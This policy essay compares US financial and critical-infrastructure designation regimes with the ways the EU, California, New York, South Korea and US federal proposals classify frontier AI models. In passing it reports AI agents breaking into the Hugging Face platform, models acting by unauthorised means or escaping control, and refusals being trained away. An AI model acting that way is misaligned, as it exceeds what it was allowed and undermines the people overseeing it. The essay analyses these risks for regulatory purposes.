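# Lessons from critical infrastructure and systemic importance designations for classifying frontier AI

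## What it means to designate a firm or an asset, and why governments do it

Designation, in regulation, is an official act or legal test that places a named firm, asset, model or sector in a class with special duties or benefits. Governments use it where failure or misuse would hurt people who have no say in how the owner runs things. A bank's shareholders, for example, have little reason to consider losses beyond the bank's own. The United States has two long-running designation regimes. One covers critical infrastructure, such as power plants, pipelines, water systems and other assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating national effect. The other covers systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs), which are financial firms whose distress or activities could threaten the whole financial system.

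Lawmakers have begun to draw similar classes for artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program performs well on a large set of examples. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable or most compute-intensive of its time, and a frontier developer is the organisation that trains it. Each law draws the line differently, but several use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the number per second. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 ×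 10²⁴, operations. Compute measures what went into a model and is only a loose indicator of its danger, as total assets are for a bank.

### An insurer and a power plant

In September 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators, placed Prudential Financial, a large life insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gives the council this power. The council voted seven to two for the designation, according to its *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013). The U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) Announces Nonbank Financial Company Designation* describes the process. The council first screened companies against uniform numerical thresholds, then used public and regulatory data to study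 those that met them, and only then asked companies for their own figures. Prudential received a letter in June explaining the proposed designation, which it contested at an oral hearing in July.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council found that distress at Prudential could threaten the financial stability of the United States, not that the company was already in trouble. One of the two dissenters, the council's independent insurance expert, objected that this conclusion depended on every insurance subsidiary failing at once, together with an unprecedented bank-style run by millions of policyholders. Prudential decided not to contest the finding further, according to American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation*. It stayed under Federal Reserve supervision until the council withdrew the finding in October 2018.

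The Department of Homeland Security keeps a classified list of infrastructure whose destruction or disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) describes how an asset gets onto the list. A state's homeland security office nominates an asset, such as a power plant, and writes a realistic scenario for its loss. The scenario generally has to cross unpublished thresholds on at least two of four measures: immediate deaths, first-year economic cost, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. Federal officials then accept or reject the nomination and sort accepted assets into Level 1 or Level 2. In May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them at Level 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

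Designation changes little at the plant. A federal adviser may call sooner to offer a security survey, which the owner can refuse. If a hurricane hits, emergency officials will already have the plant on file. The state's share of federal preparedness grants may rise, but the state does not have to spend any of the money on the plant.

### Four ways to draw the class

Prudential was designated through a case-by-case finding, and so was the plant, though by a much simpler process. This method puts most of the work on the regulator. Before the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate a company, it must weigh ten listed considerations, including leverage, short-term funding and existing supervision, and then approve the designation by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. The company has to open its books and argue its case. For MetLife, another insurer, FSOC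 (2014) counted twelve staff meetings and more than 21,000 pages of submissions, and MetLife later won in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists only four designated companies in fifteen years, none of them still designated by the end of 2018.

Large bank holding companies fall under heightened rules automatically, through a fixed numerical test rather than case-by-case designation. The regulator makes the hard judgments once, when it chooses what to measure and where to set the cutoff, and afterward mostly has to keep the cutoff up to date. The firm has to measure itself accurately. Nobody needs to show that a particular firm is dangerous, so the method is quick but crude. It can capture a harmless firm just above the cutoff and miss a dangerous one just below it, and either firm can try to manage its number. Case-by-case regimes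 also use numerical tests. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate only a company that gets at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities or has at least 85 percent of its assets in them.

A rebuttable presumption designates any firm that meets a simple criterion, but lets the firm argue against its designation. The Dodd-Frank Act contains one for large bank holding companies that took government capital in the financial crisis. If such a company changes its legal form, the law still treats it as a designated systemically important financial institution unless it persuades the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) that it poses no systemic risk. Zions Bank did so in 2018 and is the only company to have tried, according to the Congressional Research Service. The presumption requires the firm to produce the evidence, so the regulator only has to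 judge it. The voting rule matters as much as the evidence. FSOC needs a two-thirds vote either to designate an ordinary company or to release a presumed one, so a divided council leaves a company like Prudential undesignated and one like Zions designated. The EU's AI Act also uses a presumption, for models above a compute threshold.

Under the fourth method, self-identification, the firm makes the first judgment. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the cyber-security standards that NERC, the power industry's reliability body, submitted for its approval in 2006 required each company to identify its own critical assets using a risk-based method. When NERC surveyed companies about the second half of 2008, only 31 percent of the separate entities that responded reported even one critical asset. This does not prove evasion, since many small utilities may own nothing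 critical, but it worried NERC, and in 2012 FERC approved "bright line" criteria for critical assets instead. Self-identification saves the regulator work at first but requires a good deal of auditing later, partly because firms must reach a conclusion against their own interest.

Real rules combine these methods. Under a cyber-incident reporting rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed in April 2024, a company would identify its own sector and then apply a size threshold based on its number of employees or its revenue.

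### Harm from loss and harm from operation

The purpose of a class matters more than how its boundaries are drawn. Officials feared that both Prudential and the power plant would fail, which would harm others who depended on them. This is harm from loss. Harm from operation occurs when something is working, but someone misuses it or it behaves dangerously.

Two incidents from 2021, both described in the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay on AI and infrastructure policy, show the difference between infrastructure that stops delivering a service and infrastructure that keeps running but causes harm. In May, a criminal group locked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, and motorists across the southeastern United States queued for fuel as supplies ran short. In February, the sodium hydroxide setting at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 parts per million to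 11,100. *Critical Risks* attributes the change to intruders, though the cause is disputed. If staff had not caught it in time, the plant would have kept running and delivered caustic water to its customers.

A simple way to tell whether the danger lies in losing a system or in its misuse or dangerous behaviour is to ask whether switching it off would help. It would have helped at Oldsmar, but at Colonial the shutdown itself caused the damage. To guard against loss, a regulator wants capital, spare capacity, backups and a plan for orderly failure. To guard against misuse or dangerous behaviour, it wants testing before release, limits on access, and someone with the authority and the means to stop the system. Confusing the two can do damage. For example, priority restoration makes sense for a power plant but not for a system that has started attacking other people's computers.

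The Dodd-Frank Act partly reflects this distinction. The U.S. Code's *Council authority* provisions and the section that follows them say FSOC may act on either of two grounds. The distress standard covers a company whose "material financial distress" could threaten financial stability. The activities standard covers a company if the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of its activities could do so, even if the company is financially sound.

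The Financial Stability Oversight Council looks for three ways a failing company could hurt others. Its creditors and counterparties may take losses too large to absorb, its rushed asset sales may lower the prices of similar assets held by others, or its customers may lose a service that has no ready substitute. Only the third resembles a power plant failure, and the Council's finding on Prudential did not rest on it. The dissenting insurance expert noted that Prudential's markets were fragmented and that its share of them did not look large enough for its failure to leave customers without alternatives.

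The activities standard comes closer to addressing harm from a firm's operations, but the fit is loose because size and interconnectedness measure how much depends on a company, not what it does. The standard has also had little use. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) relied on the distress standard alone for both Prudential and MetLife. The insurance expert thought this was a mistake, and objected in a dissent attached to the FSOC resolution that neither Prudential nor its supervisors would learn which activities they should change. A regulator can tolerate that gap in a loss-based designation, since more capital helps whatever the cause of the distress. But a designation meant to address what a firm does fails its purpose if it doesn't identify the conduct of concern.

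Critical infrastructure law focuses even more on loss. The statute defines such infrastructure by the effects of the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets. The grid's current criteria, set out in NERC (2024), are a limited exception. They cover computer systems which, if "destroyed, degraded, misused, or otherwise rendered unavailable", would affect reliable operation, so misuse counts only as another way for the power to fail. A clearer exception is the special criteria that Homeland Security wrote for agriculture in 2010, because a single infected animal could start a catastrophe by moving through the supply chain, and a food system spreads contamination when it is working normally. GAO auditors found that these criteria more than doubled the number of food and agriculture assets on the list, and that the entries then changed so much from year to year that officials were reconsidering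 the criteria. A method that scores assets by the effects of losing them is hard to extend to assets that are dangerous while running.

Most worries about frontier AI are of this second kind. Somebody uses a model to break into computer networks or to help make a weapon, or the model carries out a task by means nobody authorised. In each case the harm comes from a working model, and switching it off would help unless copies had already spread.

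Dependence on AI is growing, however. In early 2024 the Mercatus Center judged that water, power and pipeline operators made little use of AI, but it listed uses that were maturing fast, such as forecasting wind and solar output, balancing demand on the grid and predicting when equipment needs repair. It also noted that weaknesses in a general-purpose model can pass into the products that other firms build on it. Every such use makes the model's sudden withdrawal more disruptive. A developer could end up presenting both kinds of harm, and the remedies would then conflict, because an order to stop a dangerous model would also cut off the hospital or grid operator that relies on it.

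### Burdens, benefits and the promise of rescue

Whether a firm fights a designation or asks for one depends on what comes with it. MetLife and Prudential both objected to designations that brought burdens. *US regulators label MetLife as potential threat to financial system* (Associated Press, 2014) listed a bigger capital cushion, limits on borrowing and visits from examiners. Prudential stood to save millions of dollars a year when it was released from its designation, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Designation also brought a competitive disadvantage. Edward DeMarco, the housing regulator who cast one of the two votes against designating Prudential, worried that one insurer would have to operate under different capital rules from its rivals.

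The power plant's label imposes almost no burdens, but its benefits are small and many go to others. In fiscal 2012 the federal government distributed $294 million to states and about $490 million to 31 cities under grant formulas that counted listed assets among other things. States still lost interest, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that from fiscal 2017 onwards no more than 14 of 56 states and territories submitted nominations or updates in any one year. Nine of the twelve CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders the auditors interviewed questioned whether the list was relevant or useful.

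Some designations bring both obligations and support. In an April 2024 memorandum, the US president told CISA to identify systemically important entities, the operators whose disruption would do the most national harm. The memorandum linked the list to risk-management requirements and to government help, including information.

The value of a label can also change quickly. In March 2020, CISA published advisory guidelines on which infrastructure workers were essential, and some business leaders promptly cited them to claim exemption from pandemic closure orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, labour groups and local authorities contested some of these claims, and state and local officials had to resolve the disputes. In 2008, by contrast, most power companies had identified no critical assets of their own. Together, the two cases suggest that when firms classify themselves,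 they err in whichever direction benefits them.

How broad a designation should be depends partly on its purpose. The Mercatus Center argues that officials created the critical infrastructure category for sharing information, where including too many firms does little harm, and that Congress then began to base regulation on it. A category that includes casinos and cosmetics makers is too broad to be a good basis for AI rules. This argument is persuasive about the existing category, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one.

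Designation can also create moral hazard, which is the tendency of people who expect protection from a loss to take more risk. If creditors believe that the government will never let a designated firm fail, they lend to it more cheaply and watch it less closely, and the firm can grow larger and riskier as a result. Congress made it one of FSOC's statutory purposes to eliminate the expectation that the government will shield shareholders, creditors and counterparties from losses. Yet an official list of firms whose failure would be a disaster encourages that expectation, and the Los Angeles Times described Prudential's release from designation as the end of its labelling as "too big to fail".

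The insurers' resistance is weak evidence that the burdens of designation outweighed any implied guarantee. A firm that valued the guarantee more would have welcomed the label, but managers may value their freedom more than slightly cheaper debt. For AI, the hazard would also extend beyond creditors, because officials who had declared a developer's service vital to the nation would find it harder to order it shut down.

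## Which AI models and developers the law singles out today

Most AI laws now in force single out models or developers by a fixed threshold, usually for training compute. In the European Union, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and regulators can also single out models below it. California and New York add a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall on large companies. The US federal government instead measures how good a model is at breaking into computers. It keeps the threshold secret and attaches no binding duties to the result.

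### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect the model from theft.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The official explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in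 2024 could be far behind the leaders by 2026 without having become any safer.

Because capability takes time to measure and is open to dispute, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

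Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so a developer normally knows the total compute before training ends. The provider can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, explains that under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. This helps a provider whose model has fallen behind the leaders, but not one that argues it is small or careful. The provider carries the burden of proof, much as Zions Bank did before FSOC, and its model stays in the class while the Commission considers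 the arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model that its provider never notified, or one below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output (such as biological sequences), benchmark results, autonomy, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya presumes high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. Reach and user numbers measure how many people depend on a model, while the other factors mostly concern what it can do. The annex therefore combines the harm from losing a model with the harm from operating it, and a regulator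 could designate a model mainly because many people use it.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 52. The article also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

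No list of the developers in the class appears to be public, and no developer appears to have openly contested the presumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies whose models the new rules would reach, but did not separate models with systemic risk from other general-purpose ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice is better evidence, because its safety chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter, which suggests that it expected to be in the class.

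ChatGPT could also enter an EU class under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms whose threshold is based on users instead of operations. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU qualifies as very large, but the stricter duties begin only after the Commission issues a designation decision. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million for the six months to September. At the start of 2026, the Commission had not designated it. Even a simple user threshold leaves room for argument, because ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a kind of service the law's drafters did not have in mind.

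### Compute and revenue in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent's revenue puts the group above that threshold. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing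 catastrophic risks.

SB 53 has no procedure for developers to rebut their classification, and the state has no power to extend the law to a developer below the compute threshold. Both omissions make the law easier to administer, but they also make its coverage depend heavily on the threshold, which is high. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, judged in July that only a handful of models on the market had used 10²⁶ operations or more.

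New York's RAISE Act now uses a revenue test much like California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with the revenue test. The state began registering developers in November 2026. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by January 1, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

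New York's original test was based on spending, and its current one is based on revenue. A laboratory that has raised two billion dollars from investors and spent much of it on training, but has not yet sold anything, would have met the original test but does not meet the current one. Revenue is a practical criterion because accountants already measure it and a company with $500 million in sales can afford a compliance department. But sales may begin long after a model is built, and the model can be stolen or an accident can happen in testing before then.

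South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. To fall into the Korean class, a system must also use the most advanced techniques and be capable of serious, widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights. These extra criteria narrow the class, whereas the EU's extra criteria widen it.

### The NSA's classified threshold

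President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides the point at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", but must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The definition doesn't use compute, revenue or user numbers.

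Every later step is voluntary for the developer. A developer may ask the government to determine whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order provides no penalty for a developer that never asks. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

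The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The label therefore serves partly to give defenders a powerful hacking tool before attackers have anything similar. In this respect it resembles the information-sharing side of critical infrastructure policy more than bank supervision.

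A capability test measures danger more directly than training compute does, and it works equally well on a model that took very little compute to train. But this test covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay outside the class. The agencies completed the framework in August 2026 and did not publish it. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means outsiders cannot tell which models have passed the threshold or how many developers have taken part.

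### Restrictions without a class

Federal officials have also restricted AI models without any designation scheme. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations.

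The episode shows what happens when a government has concerns about a model but no agreed class to put it in. Anthropic had no published threshold to check Fable 5 against before release and no stated condition to meet afterwards, so it negotiated. The one clear advantage of this approach was speed. A process like FSOC's, which took months for each insurer, would have been far too slow for a model customers were already using. Thomas writes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working.

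The executive order would not prevent a repeat, because its licensing clause limits only what that part of the order authorises and leaves export control law unchanged.

The Pentagon has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The label concerns whom the military and its suppliers may buy from, and it sets no threshold that other developers could measure their own models against.

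### Three proposals for a federal class

Members of Congress and others have proposed several replacements for these arrangements. One defines the covered group mainly by money, another by capability and a third by membership of an industry body.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, starts with the same compute threshold as California. (The bill as introduced gives the figure as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations but was evidently meant to be 10²⁶.) It then sorts developers into three tiers by money, including their affiliates and looking back over 36 months. The calculation is repeated on the first day of every month.

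| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

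A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. The revenue threshold for the large tier is low, averaging about $17 million a year, so spending mostly determines which developers qualify. A heavily funded laboratory with some customers would count as large under the bill but small in California and New York. A laboratory with no customers would stay in the lowest tier.

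The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict frontier models case by case, after finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon, carries out an attack or crime without meaningful oversight, or escapes control. An order could apply to a frontier developer of any size, but not to a developer whose models all fall below the compute line, however dangerous those models turned out to be.

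Such orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like only a partial answer to the Fable 5 episode, because officials who justified an export control on other grounds, such as keeping a technology from a rival country, could argue that the limit did not apply. The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that put new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, so the state tests in California and New York would lose most of their purpose.

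Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, one Democrat was still pressing for a September committee session on it. He wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still only a proposal at the start of November.

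#### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, would classify models by capability, without a compute threshold. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would cover a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the tests and revise them periodically.

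The words "could be modified" could make this class very wide. A developer can usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with access to its parameters can often train the refusals away. The bill counts what the model could do after that change. The class might also include a weak model that an expert could greatly improve with enough effort, so the board would have to decide how much modification to assume.

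A provider would have to register a covered model and give the NSA access to it at least 21 days before release. The provider would not need the agency's approval or have to fix what the agency found. It would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day for withholding access. The bill would thus turn roughly the voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409 into a requirement and extend it beyond hacking. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

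#### A FINRA for AI

The remaining proposal would create an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, backed a version in mid-2026, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop one.

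Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, gives the fullest account of who would belong. Any organisation maintaining a model trained on 10²⁶ or more operations would have to join. The supervising agency could also designate members case by case, to catch new firms "plainly structured to evade the rules". It would eventually replace the compute threshold with a capability test. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

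The membership threshold also matters because members would both pay the compliance costs and elect some of the people who write the rules. Established developers could gain from a low threshold that burdened new rivals, or from a high one that kept those rivals from voting. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor set the threshold.

The White House was reviewing the Bessent plan in late July, but by September it had turned to something looser. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the accord commits participants to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent review committee. It covers only companies that sign, so it includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, but excludes any capable developer that stayed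 away.

#### Prospects in Congress

None of this is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when pending bills lapse. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked two attempts to fast-track AI safety bills that month. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

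Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still found it unclear what form any AI legislation would take. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI risks early in 2027. Its name reflects an order, described in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence".

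### Who can change the numbers

Any fixed figure will age, and the power to revise it varies a great deal.

| Test | Current figure | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year for the upper tier | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department from 2027 |
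| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | The legislature |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations | The government, by amending a presidential decree |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; two money tiers | The Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Capability tests | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board |

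There are reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But chips are also getting cheaper and ordinary training runs bigger, so the threshold covers more and more models that are unremarkable for their time. That is a reason to raise it. The EU's text mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and the Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

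Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to consider the same two trends but could only raise the thresholds. If a model trained on 10²⁵ operations proved able to cause a catastrophe, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new act of Congress. This restriction would appeal to small developers, who would know that no regulator could extend the law to them. But it is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk.

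### A worked example

Suppose three developers each finish a model in the same month, and all three models are good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to pass the NSA's threshold, wherever that is.

The large lab has annual revenue of $15 billion and trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The newcomer has found a much more efficient training method. Training its 80-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, yet the model matches the large lab's on most benchmarks. The newcomer's revenue is $20 million, and 12,000 European businesses have registered to use the model.

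The fine-tuner is a software company with revenue of $40 billion. It downloads an open model (one whose parameters anyone may copy) that another firm trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to make the model better at security work.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | NSA under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | In the class by presumption; must notify within two weeks | Large frontier developer, with all duties | Covered frontier model; participation voluntary |
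| Newcomer | No presumption, but in the class if its capabilities match the leaders' or the Commission designates it | Outside | Covered frontier model; participation voluntary |
| Fine-tuner | Has no systemic-risk duties of its own; those stay with the open model's developer | Outside | Covered frontier model; participation voluntary |

Only the large lab gets a clear answer everywhere, because it is big on every measure that anyone has thought of using.

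The newcomer is the hard case. In California it has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, because its compute is less than a tenth of the threshold. In the EU its compute is also too low for the model to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but a provider must notify the Commission if its model has them, whatever the compute. The newcomer would have to reach that conclusion against its own interest. Most American power companies in the same position in 2008 concluded that they owned nothing critical. If the newcomer stayed silent, the Commission could designate the model itself, and the 12,000 business users would be easy evidence to start with, but it would first have to notice the model.

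The fine-tuner falls outside the rules for a different reason. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and this company used a fortieth. In California, the combined compute for the original training and the fine-tuning is 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, so the company's $40 billion in revenue makes no difference. If the open model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, coverage would depend on whether a company that only fine-tunes a frontier model has "trained" one, which the statute does not make clear.

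The NSA test singles out all three because it is applied to the finished model, regardless of how it was developed. It is also the only one of the three tests that imposes no obligations. Of the two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act would treat the newcomer and the fine-tuner as California does. The Secure AI Act would probably cover both, provided that its board wrote tests that identified their models.

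## How governments decide what counts as critical infrastructure

American officials have tried to identify critical infrastructure by sector (such as energy), asset (a particular dam), function (supplying water) and organisation (a particular utility). All four approaches rest on a legal definition that is 25 years old and contains no numerical thresholds. Being listed mostly brings help and attention, while binding duties come from other laws, many of which sort companies by size. This difference between being listed and having binding duties matters for AI because an advocacy group proposed in August 2026 that the president make AI its own sector.

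### The definition, from 1998 to the present

The idea of critical infrastructure grew out of strategic bombing. Between the world wars, American and British theorists argued that an air force could win a war efficiently by destroying the industries an enemy's economy most depended on. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied planners in World War II persistently struggled to identify the right targets, and the Axis economy often kept going after a successful strike. In the 1990s, American officials began trying to identify similarly important sites at home in order to protect them.

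President Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued in 1998, defined critical infrastructure narrowly, as physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". The directive told agencies to eliminate significant vulnerabilities within five years. The systems were too large and interconnected for that, so agencies had to manage the risk instead.

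In 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the U.S. Congress wrote the definition of critical infrastructure that still applies. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The statute does not define how much harm is debilitating, and some laws that borrow its wording use a different threshold. In a declared grid emergency, for example, the Secretary of Energy can give orders to protect electrical equipment whose loss would merely "negatively affect" the same interests.

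Later presidents kept the definition but differed on how to use it. George W. Bush's directive HSPD-7 (2003) required agencies to identify individual assets and protect them from deliberate attack. Barack Obama's PPD-21 (2013) replaced it and focused on resilience, which means keeping services running when some assets fail. It did not require agencies to identify particular assets, and it reduced the number of sectors, which had grown to 18, to 16 by merging some of them. Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22, 2024) kept the 16 sectors but brought back identification, mainly of organisations rather than assets.

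A protection policy needs a list of assets to guard. A successful resilience policy shortens that list by adding spare capacity and backups, so that losing any one asset does less harm. Governments have the same choice with AI. A government worried about hospitals relying on one developer's model could designate the developer as critical infrastructure, or it could help hospitals switch to another model within an hour.

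As of December 2026, the 2001 definition is in force and agencies still use the 16 sectors. The status of NSM-22 is less clear. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of it within 180 days, as part of a plan to give states more responsibility for preparedness. A September 2026 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, quoted in the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), noted that the memorandum was still under review in August and was no longer on the White House website. Nobody appears to have rescinded it, but a company would be unwise to rely on it when planning.

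### How a sector gets listed

A sector is mainly a way of organising cooperation. Each has a lead federal agency, a council of government bodies and a council of companies and trade associations. Companies take part voluntarily and largely decide for themselves whether they belong.

The defence act for fiscal 2021 required a review of the sector list. In the resulting report to the president, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) set out five questions for any proposed sector:

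1. Does it describe a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could its disruption have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety?
4. Does it face risks that existing policies and bodies do not fully address?
5. Do its main organisations need a continuing partnership beyond any they already have?

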